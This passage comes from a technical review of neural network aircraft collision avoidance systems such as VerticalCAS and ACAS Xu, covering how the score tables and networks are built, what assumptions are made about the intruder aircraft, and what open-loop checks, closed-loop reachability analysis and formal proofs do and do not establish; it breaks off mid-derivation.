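# Safety and verification coverage of neural aircraft collision avoidance with level and non-level intruders

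## How a neural network came to give climb and descend advisories

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, tells the pilot to climb, descend, or stop climbing or descending. Airliners have carried such systems since the 1990s. The first ones used hand-written rules, and the newest uses a large table of precomputed scores. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to replace the table, because they need far less memory, and have then tried to prove mathematically that the networks never give advice that leads to a collision. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves that the climb and descend instructions of two such networks are safe when the other aircraft is in level flight, and shows that both networks can give unsafe advice when the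 other aircraft is climbing or descending.

The aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft, which the system must avoid and does not control, is the intruder. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by designers of the newest system, describes collision avoidance as the third layer of protection, after the design of routes and altitudes and the instructions of air traffic controllers. The system acts mostly in the last minute before a possible impact. Its instructions to the pilot are called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at least 1500 ft/min".

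Engineers measure failures by counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are closer than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. Teuber and colleagues write "or" instead of "and", which would count every aircraft passing directly overhead as an NMAC; the other papers require both conditions. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs ends in contact, but the measure is convenient because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

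The older system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It projects both aircraft along straight lines, and if they would pass too close too soon, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, each after an assumed five-second delay by the pilot. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical room, then the weakest instruction in that direction that still keeps the required separation. It also has many special-case rules. In simulations, TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold when one aircraft carried it, and about 62-fold when both did and both pilots obeyed. But it alerts too often in busy airspace, and changing one rule can affect its behaviour in other situations in ways that are hard to predict. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009. Its logic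 is a numeric table with a score for every advisory in every situation. The onboard computer looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

### How the score table is made

University researchers began to study how to verify ACAS X while parts of it were still under development and closed to the public, so they built their own open system, VerticalCAS. It loosely follows an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes it as highly simplified. VerticalCAS takes five inputs and chooses among nine advisories once per second. A sister system, HorizontalCAS, advises turns.

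| | Symbol or code | Meaning | Range of the input, or target vertical rate | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $h$ | Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | −8000 to 8000 ft | |
| Input | $v_O$ | Vertical rate of the ownship | −6000 to 6000 ft/min | |
| Input | $v_I$ | Vertical rate of the intruder | −6000 to 6000 ft/min | |
| Input | τ | Seconds until horizontal separation is lost | 0 to 40 s | |
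| Input | $a_{prev}$ | Previous advisory | One of the nine below | |
| Advisory | COC | Clear of conflict | Any rate | None needed |
| Advisory | DNC | Do not climb | 0 ft/min or lower | g/4 |
| Advisory | DND | Do not descend | 0 ft/min or higher | g/4 |
| Advisory | DES1500 | Descend at least 1500 ft/min | −1500 ft/min or lower | g/4 |
| Advisory | CL1500 | Climb at least 1500 ft/min | 1500 ft/min or higher | g/4 |
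| Advisory | SDES1500 | Strengthen descent to at least 1500 ft/min | −1500 ft/min or lower | g/3 |
| Advisory | SCL1500 | Strengthen climb to at least 1500 ft/min | 1500 ft/min or higher | g/3 |
| Advisory | SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to at least 2500 ft/min | −2500 ft/min or lower | g/3 |
| Advisory | SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to at least 2500 ft/min | 2500 ft/min or higher | g/3 |

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, about 32 ft/s². A pilot who receives an advisory accelerates at the stated minimum or harder until the vertical rate is in the target range, then holds that rate. From level flight, an ownship following CL1500 at g/4 takes about three seconds to reach its target rate and gains only about 40 ft in that time. It takes between five and six seconds in total to gain 100 ft.

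The input τ reduces the horizontal geometry to the time until the aircraft are within the 500 ft horizontal limit of the NMAC definition. It equals ($r$ − $r_p$)/$r_v$, where $r$ is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, $r_p$ is the 500 ft limit, and $r_v$ is the speed at which the distance shrinks. Two aircraft 16,500 ft apart that close at 800 ft/s have a τ of 20 seconds. A vertical system cannot change the horizontal motion, so the only horizontal information it needs is the time left to create a vertical gap.

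The scores come from a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. It consists of states (here, combinations of the five inputs), actions (the nine advisories), a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines these probabilities for VerticalCAS. Over the next second, the intruder keeps its vertical rate with probability one half, and accelerates upward or downward at g/8 with probability one quarter each. An acceleration of g/8 changes the vertical rate by about 240 ft/min every second. The ownship's acceleration also takes one of three values within the range that the advisory permits, so each combination of state and advisory has nine possible next states. The table was therefore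 optimised against intruders that may climb, descend and change their vertical rate, with level intruders as a special case.

The reward consists of a large penalty for an NMAC and small penalties for issuing any alert, for reversing, strengthening or weakening an earlier advisory, and for sending the ownship through the intruder's altitude. Without the small penalties, the best policy would be to alert for every distant aircraft, and pilots would soon stop trusting it.

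Dynamic programming then turns the model into scores. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$. All scores start at zero, and the computer repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$R$ is the reward, $T$ the probability of arriving in state $s'$, and γ a discount factor that makes the procedure converge. The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average score of the states it may lead to, assuming the system chooses the best advisory from then on. Since τ counts down, one can picture the calculation as working backwards from τ = 0. States where the aircraft are already too close receive the heavy penalty, states one second earlier receive part of it, and so on out to 40 seconds. VerticalCAS has 36.4 million states, and the computation takes a few minutes.

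Katz and colleagues show that such a table may give no advisory just before a collision, because no manoeuvre would help any more and an alert still carries a penalty. VerticalCAS avoids this by using the advisory for τ = 6 whenever τ falls below 6 seconds. More fundamentally, the update maximises an average under assumed probabilities. It does not rule out NMACs, so the policy may accept a rare one in exchange for fewer alerts. Even a perfect copy of the table would therefore not be proven safe. Teuber and colleagues note that Jeannin and colleagues had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe.

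### From table to network

A table grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the computers on certified aircraft have little memory. Better hardware exists, but certifying it is slow and expensive. The problem was greatest for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, because its turn advisories need more inputs. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started with a table that thinning had already reduced from hundreds of gigabytes to a little over 2 GB. They estimated that anything below 120 MB would fit on existing avionics. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states, compared with 2.02% for a 2.4 MB neural network.

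Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to VerticalCAS. Their networks reduce storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Nine four-byte scores for each of 36.4 million states come to 1.22 GB, so that figure is for the full table, which covers 39 different vertical rates for the intruder. The networks have no input for that rate and handle only level intruders. The matching slice of the table would take up about 32 MB, so the saving is roughly 300-fold rather than the 12,000-fold suggested by the published figures. About one advisory in twenty differs from the table's, and the average doesn't show where these differences occur. Swapping a climb for a descent at τ = 7 may be dangerous, even if swapping one climb advisory for another at τ = 35 may be harmless.

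The networks themselves are simple objects. Each consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With $x_0$ for the inputs and $x_i$ for the values in hidden layer $i$, a network with $L$ hidden layers computes

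$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\, W_i x_i + b_i) \quad \text{for } i = 0, \dots, L-1$$

and finally the nine scores $W_L x_L + b_L$, without the cut at zero. Training sets the weights $W$ and constants $b$. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. Since each unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, the network behaves as a single linear function as long as the same units stay active. The input space therefore falls into a finite, though possibly enormous, number of regions with one linear function on each, and verification tools exploit this structure.

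Training for accurate scores alone does not work well, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. In the ACAS Xu work, training on the ordinary squared error preserved the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74% of the time, while an asymmetric error measure raised this to between 90 and 94%. In the VerticalCAS version, let $e$ be the network's score minus the table's. The penalty is $e^2$ for errors that favour the table's choice and $40(e^2 + |e|)$ for overrating one of the other eight advisories. The penalty for underrating the best advisory is eight times that, since there are eight wrong advisories for every right one. The network learns to exaggerate the best advisory's lead, which helps preserve the table's choice but makes the scores somewhat less accurate.

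VerticalCAS uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, to reduce running time. The single large ACAS Xu network took 50 times as long to evaluate as a table lookup, too slow for old avionics that may have to consider up to 30 intruders within a second. Julian and colleagues split it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory, and evaluated only the one that applied, which brought the running time slightly below that of the table. VerticalCAS keeps τ as an input and splits on the previous advisory alone. This split affects every proof discussed later, because a result about "the DNC network" concerns the advice that follows a "do not climb", and an encounter in which the advisory changes switches from one network to another.

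### Two families under one name

The name VerticalCAS refers to two sets of nine networks, so readers can easily mistake results about one set for results about the other.

Julian and Kochenderfer trained the smaller set of networks, which have three inputs ($h$, $v_O$ and τ) and five hidden layers of 25 units. They removed the intruder's vertical rate because they meant to study level intruders, and left restoring it to future work. Without that input, the networks cannot represent a climbing intruder, so proofs about them do not cover that case.

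The larger networks come from Julian and colleagues' paper on linear approximations of safe regions. They have four inputs, including the intruder's rate, and six hidden layers of 45 units, for a total of 270 ReLUs compared with 125 in the smaller networks. Teuber and colleagues verified networks of this design, so they could examine both level and climbing intruders on the same networks. The two source papers describe different procedures for computing the score table and slightly different limits on the pilot's acceleration, so the two sets of networks may not imitate quite the same policy even where their inputs overlap.

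### Are such networks in service?

As far as public sources show, by autumn 2026 no regulator had certified a neural network to give collision avoidance advisories, and no airline was flying with one. VerticalCAS and its networks are research systems, and Julian and colleagues stress that their system is not the ACAS Xa that real aircraft will carry.

A recent article by Bianco, *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, contradicts this, stating that onboard versions of ACAS X compress the table with deep neural networks. He names no standard or product that does so, and sources closer to the system describe it differently. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes a lookup table that the aircraft consults in real time. Katz and colleagues mention neural compression only as a subject of recent research, and write that certifying systems with neural networks will require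 new regulatory processes. Bianco has probably confused the academic work with the approved product.

Even the tabular ACAS Xa is at an early stage of adoption. A European Union regulation (2025) accepts it as an alternative to the current version of TCAS. European approval took effect in March 2025, but EUROCONTROL could not then say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there. In the United States, a bill that would press the FAA to plan for wide adoption had not yet been enacted in January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*.

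Rules for machine learning in aircraft lag further behind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to answer the public comments. A second proposal will cover individual areas of aviation. An American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), names collision avoidance as a promising use but describes uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence. The closest to an exception is a system that EASA's AI programme manager thought might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, but it detects traffic rather than telling pilots which way to go.

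## Level, steadily climbing and manoeuvring intruders, and what "operating conditions" can mean

Every claim that a collision avoidance network is safe depends on how the intruder is assumed to fly. The papers on VerticalCAS make different assumptions, and in some the reader has to infer them from a list of input ranges. The differences matter because an advisory that avoids a level intruder can lead to an NMAC with a descending one.

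### Three kinds of intruder

Let $v_I(t)$ be the intruder's vertical rate $t$ seconds into an encounter that lasts $T$ seconds.

- A level intruder has $v_I(t) = 0$ for every $t$ from 0 to $T$.
- A steadily climbing or descending intruder has $v_I(t) = c$ for every $t$ from 0 to $T$, where $c$ is a constant other than zero.
- A manoeuvring intruder changes its vertical rate at some point during the encounter, or turns.

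These definitions describe whole trajectories, but a network receives only the state at one moment. An intruder that will stay level and one that will start to climb in two seconds can both have a vertical rate of zero, so the network's inputs don't show which one is approaching.

From a given starting altitude, a level intruder can follow only one vertical path, and a steadily climbing or descending intruder can follow one for each value of $c$. A manoeuvring intruder can follow infinitely many. If it starts level and can accelerate at up to g/8 in either direction, as in the model behind VerticalCAS, then after 24 seconds it may be anywhere within about 1160 ft of its starting altitude.

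In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out which advisories are safe against any intruder with a constant velocity. Their proof covers level intruders and steadily climbing or descending ones, but not manoeuvring ones. They justify this restriction by pointing out that most planes fly in straight lines most of the time.

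Straight flight also reduces the problem from three dimensions to two. Relative to the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight horizontal line. If that line misses the 500 ft circle around the ownship, no NMAC is possible. If it crosses the circle, the vertical gap matters only while the intruder is inside. A vertical system can therefore replace the horizontal geometry with a countdown such as τ. A turn by either aircraft bends the line and makes the countdown wrong. The proofs for level intruders therefore do not cover an intruder that turns at constant altitude, even though it meets the definition of a level intruder.

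As Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption of constant velocity also excludes an intruder with its own collision avoidance system, because the intruder's pilot may react. All large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, so this exclusion applies to many encounters between airliners.

### An intruder 600 ft above

Suppose the ownship is level, the intruder is 600 ft above it, and τ is 24 seconds. The table below shows how far above the ownship the intruder is at τ = 0, when the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally. The pilot responds immediately with the minimum acceleration of g/4 (about 8.04 ft/s²). A level ownship already complies with "do not climb", so it stays level.

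| Advisory | Intruder climbs at 1500 ft/min | Intruder is level | Intruder descends at 1500 ft/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNC (do not climb) | 1200 ft | 600 ft | 0 ft: NMAC |
| DES1500 (descend at least 1500 ft/min) | 1761 ft | 1161 ft | 561 ft |
| CL1500 (climb at least 1500 ft/min) | 639 ft | 39 ft: NMAC | −561 ft |

A rate of 1500 ft/min is 25 ft/s, so the descending intruder loses 600 ft in 24 seconds and reaches the altitude of a level ownship at τ = 0. Under DES1500, the ownship needs 25/8.04 ≈ 3.1 seconds to match the intruder's rate. During that time the gap shrinks by 25²/(2 × 8.04) ≈ 39 ft, and it then stays at 561 ft while both aircraft keep descending.

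The NMAC was therefore avoidable by a wide margin. If the pilot stays level for the five-second delay that TCAS assumes and then follows DES1500, 436 ft of separation remains. The pilot could wait about 18 seconds and still keep the required 100 ft.

An advisory that is safe against a level intruder can be unsafe against a descending one, and vice versa. In this state, "do not climb" is safe if the intruder is level but ends in an NMAC if it is descending. CL1500 ends in an NMAC with the level intruder but is safe against the descending one, because the two aircraft pass through the same altitude while they are still far apart horizontally. A check against level intruders would therefore accept "do not climb" and reject CL1500, and both results would be wrong if the intruder is descending.

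The smaller VerticalCAS networks have no input for the intruder's vertical rate, so they give the same advice in all three columns. In this state, DES1500 is safe in every column. If the intruder starts at the ownship's altitude instead, each of the three advisories, kept until τ = 0, fails against one intruder: "do not climb" against the level one, DES1500 against the descending one and CL1500 against the climbing one.

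These figures do not show that any network would give the wrong advisory, but Jeannin and colleagues found a similar case in the score table of an ACAS Xa prototype. The intruder was 1200 ft above the ownship and descending at 3000 ft/min, and the ownship was climbing at the same rate. If both had continued, they would have crossed in altitude well before they met, and would have passed about 1000 ft apart. The table's advisory was "do not climb". The ownship levelled off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft were in an NMAC, with 67 ft of vertical separation at the closest point. The researchers traced the advisory mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

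### Why a change of reference frame does not rescue the proof

One might object that only relative motion matters. Someone moving up or down with a steadily climbing or descending intruder would see that intruder as level, so a proof for level intruders should apply to it too. The physics in this argument is correct. The relative altitude $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h = v_I - v_O .$$

If the intruder's vertical rate is a constant $c$, let $\hat v_O = v_O - c$ be the ownship's vertical rate relative to the intruder. Then $\dot h = -\hat v_O$, as in an encounter with a level intruder. Subtracting $c$ does not change τ, because the shift is purely vertical, or the accelerations, because $c$ is constant.

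For the intruder that descends at 1500 ft/min, the shift turns the level ownship into one that climbs at 1500 ft/min towards a level intruder 600 ft above. In a real encounter of that kind, "do not climb" would work well, because the ownship would stop climbing within 3.1 seconds and stay 561 ft below the intruder. But the ownship in the example is level with respect to the air, so it already complies and keeps flying level while the gap closes at 1500 ft/min until τ = 0.

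The shift fails because the advisories refer to absolute vertical rates. Relative to the intruder, a target rate of $v_{lo}$ becomes $v_{lo} - c$. For an intruder descending at 1500 ft/min, the target of "do not climb" becomes a climb of 1500 ft/min, and the target of DES1500 becomes zero. The strongest descent, 2500 ft/min, becomes a descent of only 1000 ft/min, while the strongest climb becomes 4000 ft/min. If the intruder descends at 3000 ft/min, it catches up at 500 ft/min even when the ownship descends at 2500 ft/min.

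A proof for level intruders would carry over directly if the network's choices made up for this. Write $A(h, v_O, v_I, \tau)$ for the advisory that the network gives, and $V(a)$ for the target rate of advisory $a$. The network would have to satisfy

$$V\big(A(h, v_O, c, \tau)\big) - c \;=\; V\big(A(h, v_O - c, 0, \tau)\big),$$

and the two advisories would also need the same direction and the same minimum acceleration. The training gives no reason to expect this. The penalty compares the network's scores with the table's one state at a time, and no term links states that have the same relative motion.

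The equation cannot hold for most intruders, whatever the network's weights. Apart from "clear of conflict", the advisories have only five target rates: −2500, −1500, 0, 1500 and 2500 ft/min. The equation therefore requires $c$ to be the difference between two of them. No two differ by 600 ft/min, so against an intruder climbing at 600 ft/min the equation fails wherever the network gives an instruction, and it would fail even if the network copied the score table perfectly. Relative rates can also exceed the range that the proofs about the networks cover. Two aircraft with vertical rates of up to 6000 ft/min can have a relative rate of 12,000 ft/min, twice the highest ownship rate in any of those proofs.

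Jeannin and colleagues use the intruder's reference frame, and their proof still holds for steadily climbing and descending intruders. The proof lets the target rate take any value, so one can insert the shifted target $v_{lo} - c$. Using the unshifted target would give false assurances, unless one reads the advised rate as relative to the intruder, as Teuber and colleagues do for their non-level counterexamples. In the ACAS Xa case above, an unshifted target of zero would predict a gap of about 578 ft, but the actual gap was 67 ft.

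Teuber and colleagues took their rules for safe advisories from this work, so the rules can be adapted to a steadily descending intruder. But they set the intruder's vertical rate to zero when they checked that a network obeys the rules, so covering other rates requires a new check in which the rate varies.

No constant shift works for a manoeuvring intruder because the intruder's reference frame accelerates. The intruder's acceleration must be subtracted from the ownship's. If the ownship accelerates downward at g/4 while the intruder accelerates downward at g/8, their relative acceleration is only g/8, half of what it would be if the intruder were not accelerating.

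### Four sets that all get called operating conditions

A system's operating conditions are the conditions in which it is meant to work (regulators call this its operational design domain). For VerticalCAS, "operating conditions" can refer to at least four different sets of conditions.

The model used to build the table covers the broadest set of vertical motions, including level, steadily climbing and manoeuvring intruders. It excludes turns because it lowers τ by one each second. The model also gives each encounter a probability. An intruder has an even chance each second of keeping its vertical rate, so it stays exactly level for 24 seconds in only about one in 17 million encounters. A typical intruder that starts level ends up about 190 ft from where it would otherwise have been, and the extreme deviation of 1160 ft is possible but extremely unlikely. A proof does not weight encounters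 by probability, so a single reachable NMAC defeats it, however improbable.

A network accepts almost any state as input. A ReLU network multiplies, adds and compares, so it will produce nine scores for an intruder 50,000 ft above just as it will for one 600 ft above. The smaller networks will also produce scores when the intruder is descending, because their inputs don't include the descent. An advisory is therefore no evidence that the network was designed for the situation.

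The training data consist of states from the table and their scores. The smaller networks learned only from level states, where the intruder's rate is zero, with about 104,000 states for each network. The advice they imitate still allows for an intruder that may start to climb or descend.

Proofs usually cover the narrowest set of encounters. Julian and Kochenderfer assumed a level intruder and reduced the ranges of altitude and ownship rate. They also limited the pilot's behaviour. After "clear of conflict", the basic version of their proof allows the ownship to accelerate at up to 3 ft/s², compared with 10.7 ft/s² in the model for the table. They expected the original limits to make a proof impossible.

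Teuber and colleagues also assumed a level intruder but kept the full ranges of the other inputs. Their theorem discards any flight that leaves those ranges, so it gives no guarantee after that point.

| Set | Intruder's vertical rate | Relative altitude | Ownship's vertical rate | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters modelled for the table | Within ±6000 ft/min, changing at up to g/8 | ±8000 ft | ±6000 ft/min | 0 to 40 s |
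| Inputs accepted by the smaller networks | Not an input | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| Inputs accepted by the larger networks | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| Training data of the smaller networks | Zero | ±8000 ft | ±6000 ft/min | 0 to 40 s |
| Proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, smaller networks | Zero throughout | ±3000 ft | ±2500 ft/min | 40 s down to 0, and afterwards |
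| Proofs by Teuber and colleagues, larger networks | Zero throughout | ±8000 ft | ±6000 ft/min | 6 to 40 s |
| Proof by Jeannin and colleagues, rules for advisories without a network | Any constant rate | Any | Any | Any |

Short descriptions of these assumptions are easy to misread. In Elena Botoeva's proposed verification benchmark for VerticalCAS, posted by ttj in *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, the intruder follows a "constant horizontal trajectory". That could mean level flight, or only that the intruder does not turn or change its horizontal speed, which would allow it to climb.

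Recent work on certification often starts from the networks' inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes nine vertical networks that take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, so Julian and Kochenderfer's proof does not apply to them. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines the operating conditions of both the vertical and the horizontal system by their state variables, with intruder speeds of 845 to 868 ft/s for the horizontal system. Julian and Kochenderfer trained their HorizontalCAS networks for a single intruder speed of 185 ft/s, so the two descriptions share no encounters even though the systems have the same name.

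Both of these papers also define τ as the time to the closest point of approach, rather than the time until horizontal separation is lost. On a head-on course at 180 ft/s, the closest approach comes 2.8 seconds after separation is lost, so a network trained on one definition and tested on the other would receive a τ value that is off by that much.

The clearest example of conflating the sets comes from the German Aerospace Center. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) take the VerticalCAS inputs as the operating conditions, with intruder rates of up to 3200 ft/min in either direction. They extend τ to 60 seconds, although the VerticalCAS table ends at 40. To measure how much of this space their test scenarios cover, they first divide the intruder's rate into 32 intervals, then merge them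 all into one because the intruder in their scenarios flies level and the relative motion is "captured through" the ownship's rate.

The reference-frame argument holds for the motion of the aircraft, but not for the network's advice, which depends separately on the intruder's vertical rate. Stefani and colleagues then remove encounters in which the ownship is below the intruder and descending, reasoning that the aircraft are moving apart. This is true if the intruder is level, but if the ownship descends at 500 ft/min and an intruder 400 ft above it descends at 1500 ft/min, they reach the same altitude after 24 seconds.

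The paper's claim that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations is therefore true at most for level intruders, although the initial operating conditions include climbing and descending ones. Stefani and colleagues state that their intruders fly level, and they explain how one of their limits would change if the intruder also moved vertically. They also present the study as a demonstration of a method and treat the exact numbers as secondary. But a reader who sees only the initial table of ranges would conclude that the tests were meant to cover intruders descending at 3200 ft/min.

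## What a passed safety check establishes

Researchers have checked collision avoidance networks in three main ways. An open-loop check examines the network's outputs for given inputs without modeling the aircraft's motion. A closed-loop check tracks how the network and aircraft affect each other over time. A proof by invariant starts from a set of states that the aircraft never leave as long as the system obeys a certain rule, and shows that the network obeys that rule. Passing an open-loop check does not by itself rule out a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Passing either of the other two does, but only for intruders that fly as the check assumes.

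### Open-loop properties

The best-known open-loop checks appear in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verification tool of that name and tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu. Each network takes the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five turn advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, unlike in VerticalCAS.

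A property of such a network states that the outputs satisfy a given inequality for every input in a given region. The tool searches the region for an input whose outputs violate the inequality. If none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. Simulated encounters cannot establish this, because they test only finitely many inputs.

The ReLUs make the search hard. Each of a network's 300 units either passes its sum on or outputs zero, which gives up to $2^{300}$ combinations, and the general problem is provably NP-complete (no known method solves every case quickly). Once a combination is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the standard simplex method can solve them. Reluplex avoids trying the combinations one by one. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily break the ReLU rule,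 and then corrects them. It splits the problem into one case where a unit is active and one where it is not only after correcting that unit five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

For a network with one input $x$ and the output max(0, $x$) + max(0, −$x$), the tool can check whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first unit's output up to 0.5. That unit's input is still zero, so the tool raises it to 0.5 too, which also sets $x$ to 0.5. The second unit's input is now −0.5, so its output must be zero, which it already is. The tool has found a solution, $x$ = 0.5, without splitting the problem into cases.

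The researchers tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Held for 41 networks, timed out for 4 |
| φ2 | Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Held for 1 network, failed for 35 |
| φ3, φ4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Each held for 42 networks |
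| φ5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Held for the one network tested |
| φ7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out for the one network tested |
| φ8 | If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed for the one network tested |

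The researchers accepted the failures of φ2 because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure of φ8 confirmed a mismatch, already seen in simulations, between the network and the score table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They warn that the tool uses rounded arithmetic, so a pass does not strictly guarantee that a property holds.

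These ten properties remain a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) turns them into 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, although some originally took days to solve. Solving all 186 determines whether these properties hold, but does not show that any aircraft avoids another.

The properties describe the intruder's position and motion at one moment and include no assumption about what it does next, so they cannot imply anything about the rest of the encounter. φ3 and φ4 forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, but any turn satisfies them. Suppose that, in this situation, the network used after a strong left turn always advises "strong right", and the network used after a strong right turn always advises "strong left". Both networks satisfy φ3 and φ4, but an ownship that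 follows their advice turns 3° to one side and back again every two seconds. At 200 ft/s it drifts sideways by only about 105 ft in 20 seconds, so an intruder approaching head-on at the same altitude comes well within 500 ft. Each property applies to one network at a time, so all ten can hold despite a fault that arises from alternating between two networks.

Julian and Kochenderfer found this pattern in HorizontalCAS. When they allowed for position errors of up to 5%, both a strong left and a strong right turn were possible in many situations, regardless of the previous advisory. They therefore could not rule out a series of reversals that ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They call input-output properties of this kind "only sanity checks".

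Robustness, another common open-loop property, requires the network to give the same advisory for every input within a small distance of a chosen one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested it around five inputs. It has the same weakness, because a network that gives the same wrong advisory everywhere would pass.

### Closed-loop reachability

To rule out a collision, a check has to account for how the aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer do this by computing, second by second, every situation an encounter could lead to.

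The inputs of the smaller VerticalCAS networks are divided into 653,600 boxes, called cells, using 380 intervals of relative altitude, 43 of the ownship's vertical rate and 40 of τ. The cells are smallest where the aircraft are close in altitude. For each cell and each of the nine networks, the tool Reluval determines which advisories the network could give anywhere in the cell. This took more than 52 million queries but only about five and a half hours of processor time.

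The next step finds the cells that the aircraft could occupy one second later. If the ownship accelerates at $a$, and the intruder is level, then with rates in ft/s

$$h' = h - v_O - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v_O' = v_O + a .$$

Suppose DES1500 is possible, with an acceleration of −12.2 ft/s², in a cell where $h$ is between 600 and 610 ft and $v_O$ is between 0 and 2 ft/s. One second later, $h$ is between 604.1 and 616.1 ft and $v_O$ is between −12.2 and −10.2 ft/s. Because $2h' + v_O' = 2h - v_O$ for any acceleration, the algorithm can cut off corners of this box that the aircraft cannot reach. It then marks as reachable every cell that overlaps the remaining region, even slightly.

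The algorithm starts with all cells at τ = 40 and repeats this step for every reachable cell and every advisory possible in it. At each step it also adds the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, because an intruder may enter from above or below. When τ reaches zero, it checks whether any reachable cell contains an NMAC. If not, it continues, because two aircraft flying in the same direction at the same speed could stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

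The computation stops with the verdict "unsafe" if it reaches an NMAC cell, and "safe" if the set of reachable cells is the same as one second earlier. Every later second must then produce the same set, so the guarantee has no time limit. Teuber and colleagues point out that most closed-loop tools cover only a fixed number of seconds. In general the set might never stop changing, but it did in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's experiments.

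The algorithm assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, and it counts a whole cell as reachable even when only part of it is. It therefore includes every real encounter and some that could never happen. If none of them contains an NMAC, the real system is safe under the model. If one does, the NMAC may be an artefact of the cells, so the method cannot prove a network unsafe.

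The guarantee also depends on where encounters begin. The proof covers encounters that start at τ = 40 seconds or at the edge of the altitude range. If the sensors pick up an intruder late, it might first appear 300 ft above the ownship with τ at 10 seconds. The proof covers that situation only if an encounter that started in one of those two ways could also have reached it.

Julian and Kochenderfer set the intruder's vertical rate to zero, so it doesn't appear in the equations. Adding the 39 rates from the score table as another dimension would raise the number of cells to about 25 million. That increase alone would not make the analysis impractical, since their analysis of HorizontalCAS used 74.1 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time. But the networks would also need the rate as an input, and if the intruder could change its rate, each cell would lead to many more cells.

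### The safe region of an advisory

Cells introduce errors because they replace exact curves with boxes. For vertical manoeuvres, the exact curves are simple enough to work with directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) showed this in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, which extends their earlier work on ACAS X. They ask where an intruder must be for a given advisory to prevent every NMAC.

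Suppose the advisory is to climb at $v_{lo}$ or faster, and the pilot must accelerate at $a_{lo}$ or harder to get there. The nominal trajectory is the path of a pilot who does the bare minimum. If $v$ is the ownship's initial vertical rate and the pilot responds at once, the height gained after $t$ seconds is

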